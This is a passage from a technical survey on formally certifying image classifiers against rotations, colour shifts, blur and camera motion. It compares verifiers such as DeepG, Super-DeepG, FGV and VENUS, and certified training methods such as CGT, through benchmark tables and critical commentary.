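Super-DeepG adds the right-hand side to the line's constant term B. It matches DeepG's tolerance ε when the number of pieces N is at least LW/(2ε). For MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues found a largest L of 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree. They used 247 pieces for intervals of 1 degree and ε = 0.001.

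The program runs in the auto_LiRPA library as a first layer before the classifier, like the semantic layers for colour. It takes the angle as its input and supplies the lines for each pixel, and CROWN then bounds the network.

Cohen and colleagues compared it with DeepG on the networks from the 2019 paper, using 100 test images per row. Here the percentages are of all images, including those the network misclassified from the start.

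| Images and change | Interval width | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86%, 48.38 s | 86%, 0.13 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98%, 210.72 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65%, 2,389.70 s | 65%, 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69%, 248.13 s | 75%, 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 69%, 278.29 s | 69%, 0.18 s |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel both ways | 0.2 pixels | 98%, 460.93 s | 98%, 1.34 s |

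For rotation on MNIST, 98% is the network's ordinary accuracy, so both programs certified every image that could possibly pass.

Super-DeepG is up to 526 times as fast as DeepG on MNIST, but part of the speedup comes from the hardware. DeepG has no graphics processor version and ran on an old 20-core Xeon processor, while Super-DeepG ran on a V100 graphics card. Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG was slower on their machine than in its original paper. For the CIFAR-10 rotation, they measured 2,390 seconds for DeepG, which makes Super-DeepG 1,258 times as fast. Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds for DeepG with the same certified share, which would make Super-DeepG about 41 times as fast. The two groups may have used different settings, so neither ratio reliably measures how much the new formulas contribute.

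Super-DeepG and FGV both ran on the V100, so their comparison is fairer. FGV was at least as fast on most networks trained for it. While certifying nearly the same share of images, it took 0.0020 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 0.17 for Super-DeepG. On CIFAR-10 the times were about the same, at 1.04 and 0.97 seconds.

On networks without such training, FGV did much worse. These are its results for rotations of up to 10 degrees on the CIFAR-10 network for which Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.90 seconds:

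| FGV's interval width | 0.002° | 0.0002° | 0.00002° | 0.000002° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 6% | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| Seconds per image | 0.57 | 5.39 | 44.40 | 443 |

With exact arithmetic, the interval bounds would approach the true scores as the intervals shrank, so the certified share should keep rising. Rounding may explain why it stops at 23%. The narrowest interval is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians wide, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 10 degrees are 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians apart. If FGV uses 32-bit numbers, PyTorch's default, narrower intervals can't raise the share further.

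Cohen and colleagues also tested a TinyImageNet network from the 2024 verification competition. The network had no geometric training and labelled 59 of the 100 test images correctly.

| Change | Super-DeepG | Best result for FGV |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±5° | 18%, 3.73 s | 10%, about 10 s |
| Scaling ±2% | 36%, 4.34 s | 35%, 12.96 s |
| Shearing ±2% | 48%, 3.16 s | 47%, 8.96 s |

FGV ran out of memory with narrower intervals for rotation. It verified just one fewer image for scaling and shearing, but took about three times as long.

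Rotation probably has the lowest certification rates because its range moves pixels farther. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, rotating by 5 degrees moves the corners by 3.9 pixels, scaling by 2% moves them by 0.9, and shearing by 2% moves them by 0.6. These rates therefore don't show that shearing is easier to certify than rotation when both move pixels equally far.

### Few wide intervals or many narrow ones?

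Batten and colleagues argue against splitting the range into many parts because each part requires another run of the verifier. Computing better bounds for a wide interval takes only a few small linear programs and a single run. Cohen and colleagues reply that splitting is a very effective way to gain precision and that a graphics processor makes the extra runs cheap. The MNIST results for rotations of up to 30 degrees support them:

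| Method | Intervals | Certified | Seconds per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 10 | 86% | 48.38 | Processor |
| Two pieces, VENUS | 10 | 91% | 28.3 | Processor |
| Super-DeepG | 10 | 86% | 0.13 | Graphics card |
| DeepG | 60 | 98% | 210.72 | Processor |
| Super-DeepG | 60 | 98% | 0.40 | Graphics card |
| FGV | 24,000 | 70% | 2.81 | Graphics card |

Using 60 intervals instead of 10 raises the certified share by 12 percentage points, while the second piece and the more precise verifier together raise it by 5. Super-DeepG with 60 intervals also takes far less time than the piecewise method with 10. However, Cohen and colleagues couldn't run the piecewise method, so they used the figures in Batten and colleagues' paper, which were measured on a different computer.

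Each group's preference also suits its verifier. VENUS solves a mixed-integer program for every interval, so 60 intervals would take a lot of computation. CROWN needs only matrix operations, which a graphics card can do for many intervals at once. Narrower intervals don't always give better results. FGV's bounds are so loose that it does much worse than the other methods even with 24,000 intervals. For one parameter and a network without special training, the best choice at present is single lines on moderately narrow intervals.

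The answer could be different with more parameters. Sixty intervals for each of three parameters make 216,000 boxes, so it becomes more valuable to cover the same range with fewer boxes. But Super-DeepG's own calculation also grows, because it needs N pieces in every dimension. With 250 pieces per dimension and four parameters, it would need 3.9 billion points per pixel. The published tests of Super-DeepG cover only single transformations, with at most two parameters, whereas DeepG's 2019 tests included combinations such as scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness.

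### Estimated bounds for large networks

None of these methods has produced rotation certificates for a standard ImageNet classifier. GeoRobust can analyse such networks because it needs only their outputs, but its lower bounds are based on an estimated slope.

GeoRobust's lower bound relies on another unproven assumption, that a bound for one box holds for all of them. Wang and colleagues take the lowest margin found so far at the centre of any box and subtract the largest estimated slope times a measure of that box's size. Even if the slope is correct, the result bounds the margin only inside that box. If the true minimum lies in a large box that the search has barely explored, the reported bound can be too high.

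In tests with one parameter, GeoRobust's estimates agreed closely with grid search. It classed 98.2% of MNIST images as robust to rotations of up to 50 degrees and 74.8% of CIFAR-10 images as robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees, the same percentages as the grid search. This agreement shows that the estimates are good, but it does not make them certificates. Wang and colleagues also list lower rates for DeepG and the rotation layer, but they took those from other papers, so the networks differed as well as the methods.

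GeoRobust is much faster than a full grid when several parameters vary. For an ImageNet ResNet50 under combined rotation, translation and scaling, both methods gave a robust share of 46%, while random trials gave 49% because they missed some failures. GeoRobust averaged 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four.

A later method, H²V, replaces several parameters with one by following a curve that winds through the whole parameter box. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) repeatedly estimate how fast the margin can change along this curve and use the estimate to compute a lower bound. They also applied the method to long video sequences. They acknowledge that the search may stop at a local minimum and wrongly report a network as robust, so Cohen and colleagues class the method as unsound.

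## Training networks so that the certificates succeed

The verifiers described so far take the classifier as given, but training can change it. Training affects the true robust range, the certified range and the accuracy on unaltered images. If it raises both the certified range and the grid attack's upper bound on the true range, the classifier has probably become more robust. If only the certified range rises, the classifier may just have become easier to analyse.

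### Adding changed images to the training data

The simplest method, data augmentation, adds changed images to the training set. Mohapatra and colleagues compared traffic-sign networks of the same shape, trained with and without colour-shifted images. They certified both kinds of network using the semantic layer and splitting. One unit of hue is again 60 degrees.

| Change | Certified, ordinary | Certified, augmented | Grid attack, ordinary | Grid attack, augmented |
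|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 2.310 | 2.407 | 2.388 | 2.474 |
| Saturation | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| Lightness | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.398 |

The certified ranges rose by 4%, 5% and 9%, and the attack bounds rose by almost the same percentages. Augmentation therefore seems to have made the networks slightly more robust without making them easier to verify. The gains are small, so differences between training runs could explain some of them. Hue also had little room for improvement, because 3 units in either direction cover the whole colour wheel.

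### Training against attacks

Adversarial training uses an attack to choose the training images. In the ℓ∞ version, the attack searches the pixel ball around each image for the point with the highest loss, and the network trains on that point.

For the two MNIST networks compared earlier, ℓ∞ training probably made the network slightly less robust to rotation, but it raised the certified angle from 90% to 99% of the attack bound.

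The loss of robustness is larger when colour changes too. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that changes hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another. It adjusts each parameter by gradient ascent and also searches for the most damaging order. They then used this attack, together with an ℓ∞ attack, for adversarial training. These are the accuracies of ResNet50 networks:

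| Images | Training | Unaltered | Five semantic changes | The same plus ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attacks | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined attacks | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ attacks | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | Combined attacks | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

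ℓ∞ training roughly halved the accuracy under semantic changes on both datasets. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, three other ℓ∞ methods left between 7.9% and 9.8%, compared with 29.9% after ordinary training. So robustness in a pixel ball doesn't carry over to these changes, and training for it can make a classifier worse at handling them.

Training on the combined attack works much better, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. It helps mainly against combinations. When the attack changed only hue on ImageNet, the network trained this way had an accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 50.9% for the ordinary network.

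This method, which Hsiung and colleagues call generalized adversarial training, gives no certificates. The accuracies in the table are only upper bounds on the share of robust images. The true share may be well below them, because the combined attack relies on gradients, and Engstrom and colleagues had found gradient ascent much weaker than random trials for rotation.

### Certified Geometric Training

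A network can instead train directly on a verifier's bounds. For geometric changes, this requires a very fast verifier. Mohapatra and colleagues' program took 22.8 seconds to compute interval bounds for one batch of 128 rotated CIFAR-10 photographs. One pass over the 50,000 training images would therefore take about two and a half hours, not counting the time to compute the network's bounds. FGV, the verifier based on interval bounds, takes 0.0026 seconds per batch.

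Yang and colleagues built FGV for this purpose. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), processes each training image as follows:

1. Pick a random parameter value θ from the full range, such as an angle between −10 and 10 degrees.
2. Surround it with a small interval from θ − ν to θ + ν.
3. Use FGV to bound every pixel over this interval, then pass the bounds through the network to get an interval for each class score.
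4. Form the worst-case scores, which are the lower end for the correct class and the upper end for every other class.
5. Adjust the network to reduce κ · (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

The loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class has a much higher score than the others. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a score of 2.5 and the only other class 0.75. Their ordinary loss is 0.16. If the first network's score intervals are [2, 3] and [0, 1.5], its worst-case scores are 2 and 1.5, giving a loss of 0.47. If the second network's intervals are [1, 4] and [−1, 2.5], its worst-case scores are 1 and 2.5, giving a loss of 1.70. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these networks, but CGT favours the first because its intervals are narrower.

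Training begins with the ordinary loss alone. The weight κ then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while the interval grows from zero to its final width. For rotation, the final width is 0.5 degrees on MNIST and 0.001 degrees on CIFAR-10. Bounding the full range of 20 degrees for a CIFAR-10 photograph would take 20,000 such intervals at every step, so CGT samples one. Over the training run, it bounds less than 1% of the range for any photograph. FGV later checks the entire range, so the certificate doesn't depend on this sampling.

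Yang and colleagues start with an interval width at which the most variable pixel changes by about as much as a typical ℓ∞ radius, and they reduce the width if the network performs badly. Wider intervals generally give more certificates but lower accuracy. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, widening the intervals raised the certified share from 45.6% to 51.7% and lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 69.8%. An even wider setting reduced both.

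The results below are for complete test sets of 10,000 images, with a Wide ResNet for Tiny ImageNet:

| Images | Change | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | Translation ±2 pixels both ways | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
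| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 71.3% | 42.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Shearing ±2% | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scaling ±2% | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation ±5° | 32.2% | 17.4% |

The improvement was greatest for the four-parameter change on MNIST, for which DeepG had certified only 34 of 100 images on a network trained against attacks. The training requires little computation. On CIFAR-10, one pass over the data took 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 for augmentation alone. The Wide ResNet needed about 98 seconds per pass on four graphics cards.

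### What the certificates cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues also compared CGT with simpler training methods. All of them used changed images, and FGV computed all the certificates:

| Added to the changed images | MNIST translation: accuracy | Certified | CIFAR-10 rotation: accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
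| Interval bounds on pixel balls | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Compared with augmentation alone, CGT lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. Training on bounds for pixel balls lowers accuracy by 21.5 points on CIFAR-10 and results in fewer certified images. The ball of radius 2/255 lets every pixel vary over a range about 60 times as wide as CGT's average pixel interval, so the network must correctly classify many images that no rotation produces.

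The networks that score zero in the table may still be robust. DeepG certified 77% of 100 digits for the same translation on a network trained with changed images and ℓ∞ attacks, whereas FGV certified none for a network trained the same way. The comparison didn't test the networks with attacks, so we can't tell how much of CGT's gain comes from greater robustness and how much from easier verification.

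A better verifier also weakens the case for this training. Using a Tiny ImageNet network without geometric training, Cohen and colleagues certified about the same share of images for rotation as CGT did with its Wide ResNet, and more than 1.5 times the share for scaling and shearing. The networks differ and Cohen and colleagues tested only 100 images, so these results don't isolate the effect of training. But their network was also far more accurate, at 59% against CGT's 32 to 36%, and an image can be correctly certified only if the network classifies it correctly.

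CGT's most striking result is for a network that predicts a steering angle from a driving scene. Here the worst-case loss compares both ends of the predicted interval with the true angle. With rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, the results were:

| Training | Average error | Certified average error | Average width of the certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed images only | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
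| Changed images and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, gave the most accurate network. But FGV could prove almost nothing about either network trained without CGT, because their certified intervals covered nearly every steering angle. The network trained with CGT was more accurate than the first network, and Yang and colleagues think the interval bounds also reduced overfitting.

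### Training for several pixel balls at once

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls together. For each ball, an attack finds a damaging image, and the loss uses interval bounds on a small box around it. The simplest version adds the two losses. Unlike combined adversarial training, this method produces networks that a verifier can certify.

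They also used FGV to test these networks on geometric changes they hadn't been trained on. In this CIFAR-10 table, "four changes" means the last CIFAR-10 combination from the CGT results. The bottom row repeats CGT's figures, which come from three networks, each trained for its own change.

| Training | Accuracy | Rotation ±10° | Rotation and shearing ±2 | Four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 51.8% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 23.3% |
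| ℓ2 ball | 78.6% | 36.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, losses added | 51.3% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 28.2% |
| CGT | 70.1–80.5% | 63.2% | 51.0% | 42.3% |

Training on bounds for pixel balls helps somewhat with geometric certificates, since FGV could certify almost no rotations after augmentation alone. This is probably because the network learns to keep its bounds narrow on small boxes, and FGV's intervals are also small boxes. Much of the remaining gap to CGT is due to low accuracy. For rotation with shearing, the network trained on both balls is certified on about 81% of the images it labels correctly, compared with 73% for CGT.

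On MNIST, transfer worked well only for small changes. The ℓ∞ network had certificates for 95.6% of digits under a combination of five small changes, close to CGT's 96.3%. The figure fell to 54.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 20.9% for translations of up to two pixels, far below CGT. Training on both balls raised the average over four tests by at most 0.6 percentage points, too little to be meaningful with 1,000 images.

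Jiang and colleagues see their results as confirming Mangal and colleagues' argument that ℓp robustness is the foundation for other kinds of robustness. The certificates support this for small geometric changes, partly because networks trained for ℓp robustness are easier to verify. The attacks by Hsiung and colleagues are evidence against it for colour changes.

Transfer in the other direction is weak. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, the CGT network for rotation was certified on only 1.6% of images, and the other two CGT networks on 32.2% and 33.2%. A network trained on both balls reached 61.2%. The figure for rotation may be so low because CGT's training intervals for rotation let pixels vary by only 0.0003 on average, compared with 0.006 to 0.009 for the other two networks. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results are identical for all three CGT networks, which suggests an error in the table, so they are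 best ignored.

### Certified training for colour and lighting

No published work appears to train a classifier on a verifier's bounds for hue shifts or for brightness alone. CGT has included brightness and contrast only in combination with geometric changes, and only over tiny ranges. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports certificates for shifts of hue, saturation and brightness, but the certificates are statistical and the networks were trained with random noise.

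There is no obvious technical obstacle to training networks for changes of colour. Yang and colleagues say their loss works for any change whose pixel intervals can be computed, including these. A hue interval of 1.9 degrees changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, and about 190 such intervals would cover the colour wheel. FGV used roughly 100,000 intervals for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees.

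It is harder to decide which colour changes a network should learn to ignore. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) examines models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and warns that training them to withstand lighting changes can leave them unable to distinguish colours. Its remedy, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness widely during training but leaves hue unchanged. On a task that depended on colour, the robot trained with ChromaGuard succeeded in 88.8% of trials under a spotlight attack, compared with 45.0% when training used narrower ranges of brightness and saturation. Without the attack, the robot trained with ChromaGuard never picked up an object of the wrong colour. These are test results, not certificates, but certified training for a traffic-light classifier, for example, would also require choosing which colour changes to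 ignore.

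## Camera motion, blur and changes learned from data

A brightness layer adds the same number to every pixel, but real lighting is rarely uniform. A lamp brightens nearby objects more than the rest, and a building casts a shadow over part of a scene. Suppose a shadow lowers the left pixel of the earlier two-pixel image (0.6, 0.5) by 0.15. The image becomes (0.45, 0.5), and the margin x₁ − x₂ drops from 0.1 to −0.05. This changes the predicted class, even though the classifier has a valid certificate for every brightness shift smaller than 0.5.

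Many cameras also process the light they measure, storing roughly its 1/2.2 power, so doubling the light multiplies each stored value by about 1.37. A dark pixel goes from 0.1 to 0.14 and a brighter one from 0.6 to 0.82, so adding the same amount to every pixel can't reproduce both changes. A contrast layer that multiplies every value by the same factor fits them well, at least until the camera readjusts its exposure or colours.

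So a certificate for a formula guarantees that the label stays the same only if the real change turns the picture into one that the formula can produce. Whether real changes do this depends on the scene and the camera, and a verifier can't check it. Researchers have tried to bring the certified changes closer to real ones by writing formulas for more kinds of change, by working out what a moving camera would record, and by training networks on photographs of real changes.

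### Blur and haze

A blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table of weights is the kernel, and applying it at every position is a convolution. A 3 by 3 box blur gives all nine pixels the weight 1/9. To vary its strength t from 0 to 1, we can mix the original image with the fully blurred one:

x_i′ = x_i + t·(b_i − x_i), where b_i is the value of pixel i after the full blur.

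Both x_i and b_i are constants for a given picture, so this is a linear layer with the single input t. For example, in a picture of a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background, the box around a pixel on the line contains three white pixels, so b_i is 1/3 and the layer computes 1 − 2t/3. For the pixels directly beside the line, it computes t/3. The layer describes exactly the pictures between the sharp line and the blurred one, whereas a pixel ball needs a radius of 2/3 to contain the full blur. Averages of pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so the layer needs no clipping. As with unclipped brightness shifts, the convex hull contains only images that the transformation can produce.

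Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use linear layers of this kind for box blur, sharpening and camera shake, which smears the picture along a line. They also split the range of strengths into parts. On several standard benchmarks, they certified some images where their baseline certified none. They believe theirs is the first method for specific convolutions such as camera shake. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had already pointed out that an exact solver can handle convolutions if the changed images form a union of polytopes (shapes with flat sides), the simplest case being a line segment.

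If only whole kernel sizes matter, a verifier can try them all. Pei and colleagues did this for filters that take the average, median, minimum or maximum of a square of pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows only 223 sizes of square, from 2 by 2 up to the whole picture, but checking these leaves out every blur between two sizes.

A fixed kernel for camera shake has a similar gap, because a real camera can shake in any direction. One solution makes every weight of the kernel a parameter. Each new pixel value is then a sum of weights times constants, so the layer stays linear and has nine inputs for a 3 by 3 kernel or 25 for a 5 by 5 one. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) presents VeriDou, a tool that covers continuous ranges of kernels instead of predefined patterns and combines them with independent noise in each pixel. As with contrast, the layer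 stays linear if the noise is added last, but the noise adds one input per pixel.

Haze has the same form as blur if b_i is the colour of the fog. *DeepCert* verified the haze levels compared earlier with pixel balls. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If it blocks half the light from an object 100 metres away, it blocks three quarters of the light from one at 200 metres. A single haze level therefore fits only the parts of a scene at one distance, and a better formula needs the distance of every pixel.

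### Uneven light

A smooth lighting change can also be a layer. Let (u_i, v_i) be the position of pixel i, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1, and multiply each pixel by a factor that varies across the picture:

x_i′ = x_i·(1 + c₀ + c₁u_i + c₂v_i).

The pixel value and position are constants, so this is linear in the three parameters, apart from the final clipping. Adding the squares of the coordinates and their product raises the number of parameters to six and lets the light be brightest in the middle. Medical scanners produce smooth variations like this, which radiologists call bias fields. For the two-pixel image, a light that is 20% weaker on the left gives (0.48, 0.5), which the classifier gets wrong, and the brightness certificate would not reveal this error.

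Current verifiers can solve some problems of this type. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that takes problems from four older benchmarks, including one on bias fields in CIFAR-10 photographs, and rewrites the networks to make them harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems. But bias fields are smooth, so they can't reproduce the sharp edge of a shadow.

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses the same kind of perturbation set as Luo and Liu, made of weighted averages of an original picture and altered versions, for example with different weather, motion blur or dust on the lens. The pictures being averaged can be real photographs. This suits lighting particularly well, because light from separate lamps adds up. If we photograph a scene with a lamp on and again with it off, the picture at any dimmer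 setting is exactly a weighted average of those two, including the shadows.

Mixing two pictures to represent the lighting between them is exact only if pixel values are proportional to the light. Suppose a pixel receives 0.2 units of light with the lamp off and 0.8 with it on. At half power it receives 0.5, which the camera stores as 0.73. Averaging the two stored values gives 0.69, which is about ten steps too low on a scale of 0 to 255. An engineer could avoid this error by mixing the pictures before the camera's conversion and adding the conversion to the classifier as an extra layer.

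### What a moving camera records

Averaging pictures doesn't work for movement, because it blends two views instead of producing the view halfway between them. The 2024 paper on keypoint detection therefore leaves camera movement to future work.

Durand and colleagues derive the moved picture from geometry. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight. It sends the point (u₀, v₀) in one view to

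u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃)/(h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)

in the other, and the formula for v has the same denominator. In rotation, scaling and shearing the denominator is always 1. Here it varies across the picture, which is how distant parts come out smaller. The nine coefficients follow from the camera's focal length f, its change of position and angle, and the position of the surface.

Turning the camera sideways by an angle ψ, called yaw, is the simplest example. Let a and b be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the image. Its source point in the original picture is at

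a₀ = f·(f sin ψ + a cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ), b₀ = f·b/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ).

With f = 100 pixels and a turn of 5 degrees, the centre pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels to the right. The pixel at (40, 20) takes its value from (50.5, 20.8), and the one at (−40, 20) from (−30.2, 19.4). Objects on the right therefore become about 4% shorter and those on the left about 3% taller, a change that rotating or scaling the flat picture cannot produce.

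The remaining steps follow the method of Batten and colleagues, with piecewise linear bounds and the VENUS verifier. Durand and colleagues extend the proven limit on how fast a pixel can change so that it also covers homographies. The limit would fail if the homography's denominator reached zero, but for the networks' images this happens only at angles of 72 degrees or more. They also made the bounds faster to compute, cutting the time per image from 910 seconds to 99 for flat rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10.

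The geometry holds only if the scene is flat, nothing moves in front of it as the viewpoint changes, and the engineer knows the lens distortion. A traffic sign or a runway roughly meets these conditions. If the camera turns without changing position, the first two are unnecessary, because objects along one line of sight stay on one line of sight. Certificates for turning can therefore cover scenes of any shape, while certificates for moving the camera require a flat surface at a known distance.

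### Certified shares for camera motion

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each dataset. These are the percentages that stayed correct with a proof, for one network per dataset:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° (tilting the picture) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° (turning up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
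| Yaw, 0° to 5° (turning sideways) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Camera roll produces an ordinary rotation of the image, and in this set-up sideways movement produces a shear. Durand and colleagues suggest that networks handle these two better because training often includes them and because they are closer to attacks that change pixel values within a fixed bound.

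The size of the movement may matter more. Handwritten digits have no real camera, so Durand and colleagues chose the focal lengths. The 72-degree limit implies a focal length of at least about 1.5 image widths. At that focal length, a yaw of 5 degrees shifts an MNIST digit by nearly 4 pixels, while a roll of 5 degrees moves even the corners by only 1.7. Mohapatra and colleagues' small MNIST classifiers withstood translations of 4.1 to 5.5 pixels on average, so many digits may actually be misclassified at this yaw. The share of MNIST digits certified against yaw falls steadily with the angle, from 76% at 1 degree to 41% at 4 degrees and zero at 10.

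An image without a certificate hasn't necessarily failed, because VENUS may have found a spurious counterexample or run out of time. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, 50 of the 100 yaw problems timed out and 6 succeeded, so VENUS could certify anywhere from 6% to 56% with unlimited time. Durand and colleagues didn't split the angle range, although splitting had raised certified shares considerably for flat rotation. They also report no grid attack, which would show how many failures are real.

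The zeros for traffic signs need even more caution. The main results list 178 timeouts over the six movements, with an average verification time of almost 90 minutes, but the extended results, which mark timeouts in brackets, show none for this network. It is therefore unclear how many signs VENUS rejected and how many it left undecided.

The network is also unusual. According to Ladner and colleagues, all its weights are +1 or −1, to save memory and energy, and it labels 81.5% of German signs correctly. The competition included 45 pixel-ball problems for this network and two similar ones. No tool proved robustness in any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. By contrast, Mohapatra and colleagues' ordinary traffic-sign network was certified for an average of 31.5 degrees of rotation, though against only one other class. The lack of proofs is therefore evidence about this type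 of network more than about traffic signs.

A turning camera also brings new parts of the scene into view at one edge, and the original picture doesn't contain them. The main tests fill the gap with black. Durand and colleagues compared other fillings for yaw on CIFAR-10:

| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Repeated edge pixels | Mirrored picture | Opposite edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
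| 0° to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

The choice of how to fill the missing strip matters for small angles, where a black stripe is an extra disturbance that a real camera wouldn't add. For traffic signs, mirroring changed nothing. None of the fillings reproduces what the camera would have recorded, so these certificates don't strictly cover real turns. Cropping the classifier's input from a larger photograph would solve this, because the photograph would contain the missing strip.

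In April 2026 Durand and colleagues added two missing terms to their code, including one in the limit on how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. Without that term the limit can be too low, which may make a bound that relies on it unsound. They don't say whether they repeated the experiments.

### The runway classifier

The most practical test concerns a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help pilots decide whether to land or go around. Durand and colleagues trained it on LARD, a collection of landing-approach pictures, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. They labelled a picture as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and left out pictures where it covered 1 to 25. The network classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly.

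Only 16% of the pictures received a certificate for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and only 1% for turns of up to 1 degree. Durand and colleagues describe this as a practical vulnerability, which is hard to believe for the 10-centimetre movements. In their geometry, when a camera at height z moves sideways by Δ, a pixel shifts by bΔ/z, where b is again the pixel's vertical distance from the centre. (The paper's matrix gives this result, but the line below it has f in place of one z.) At a height of 100 metres, a 10-centimetre movement shifts pixels in such a small picture by at most 0.016 pixels, which changes a pixel's value by at most four steps out of 255.

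The bounds may be wider than that. In the benchmark tests, Durand and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.01 when moving each line to make it a sound bound. If they used the same tolerance here, each pixel could vary independently by about 2.5 steps in either direction, even for a camera that hardly moved. Networks without robust training often fail under independent pixel changes of that size. The network's training pictures included random rotations of up to 10 degrees, so a certified share of 1% for 1 degree also suggests that the low share is partly due to the verifier. Testing a few hundred camera positions per picture would show how often the classifier itself fails.

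### Camera motion in a scanned room

Objects in a room have depth, and nearer ones hide those behind them. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, accounts for this with a point cloud, a dense three-dimensional scan of the room. A program projects the points onto the image for camera positions in a small range and records each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier receives these ranges as a box, as in weighted conversion. The networks have four or six convolutional layers and classify 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 kinds of object.

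α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a tool called Bright each solved 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The ranges are minute, though. A typical problem lets the camera move by a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction or turn by 0.00025 degrees. If every neighbouring interval were as easy, a movement of 1 centimetre would take 500 such proofs and a turn of 1 degree would take 2,000. That is a manageable number for networks of this size, but the boxes ignore how pixels change together, and someone has to scan the room first.

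### Sets learned from pairs of pictures

For some changes there is neither a formula nor a scan, only examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of pictures, an original x and an altered version of it, and train a generator g(z, x) that turns the original into altered versions. The short list of numbers z, called a latent code, determines which alteration the generator applies. The perturbation set is

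S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This is a semantic layer whose formula comes from training, with the latent ball as the allowed range of inputs.

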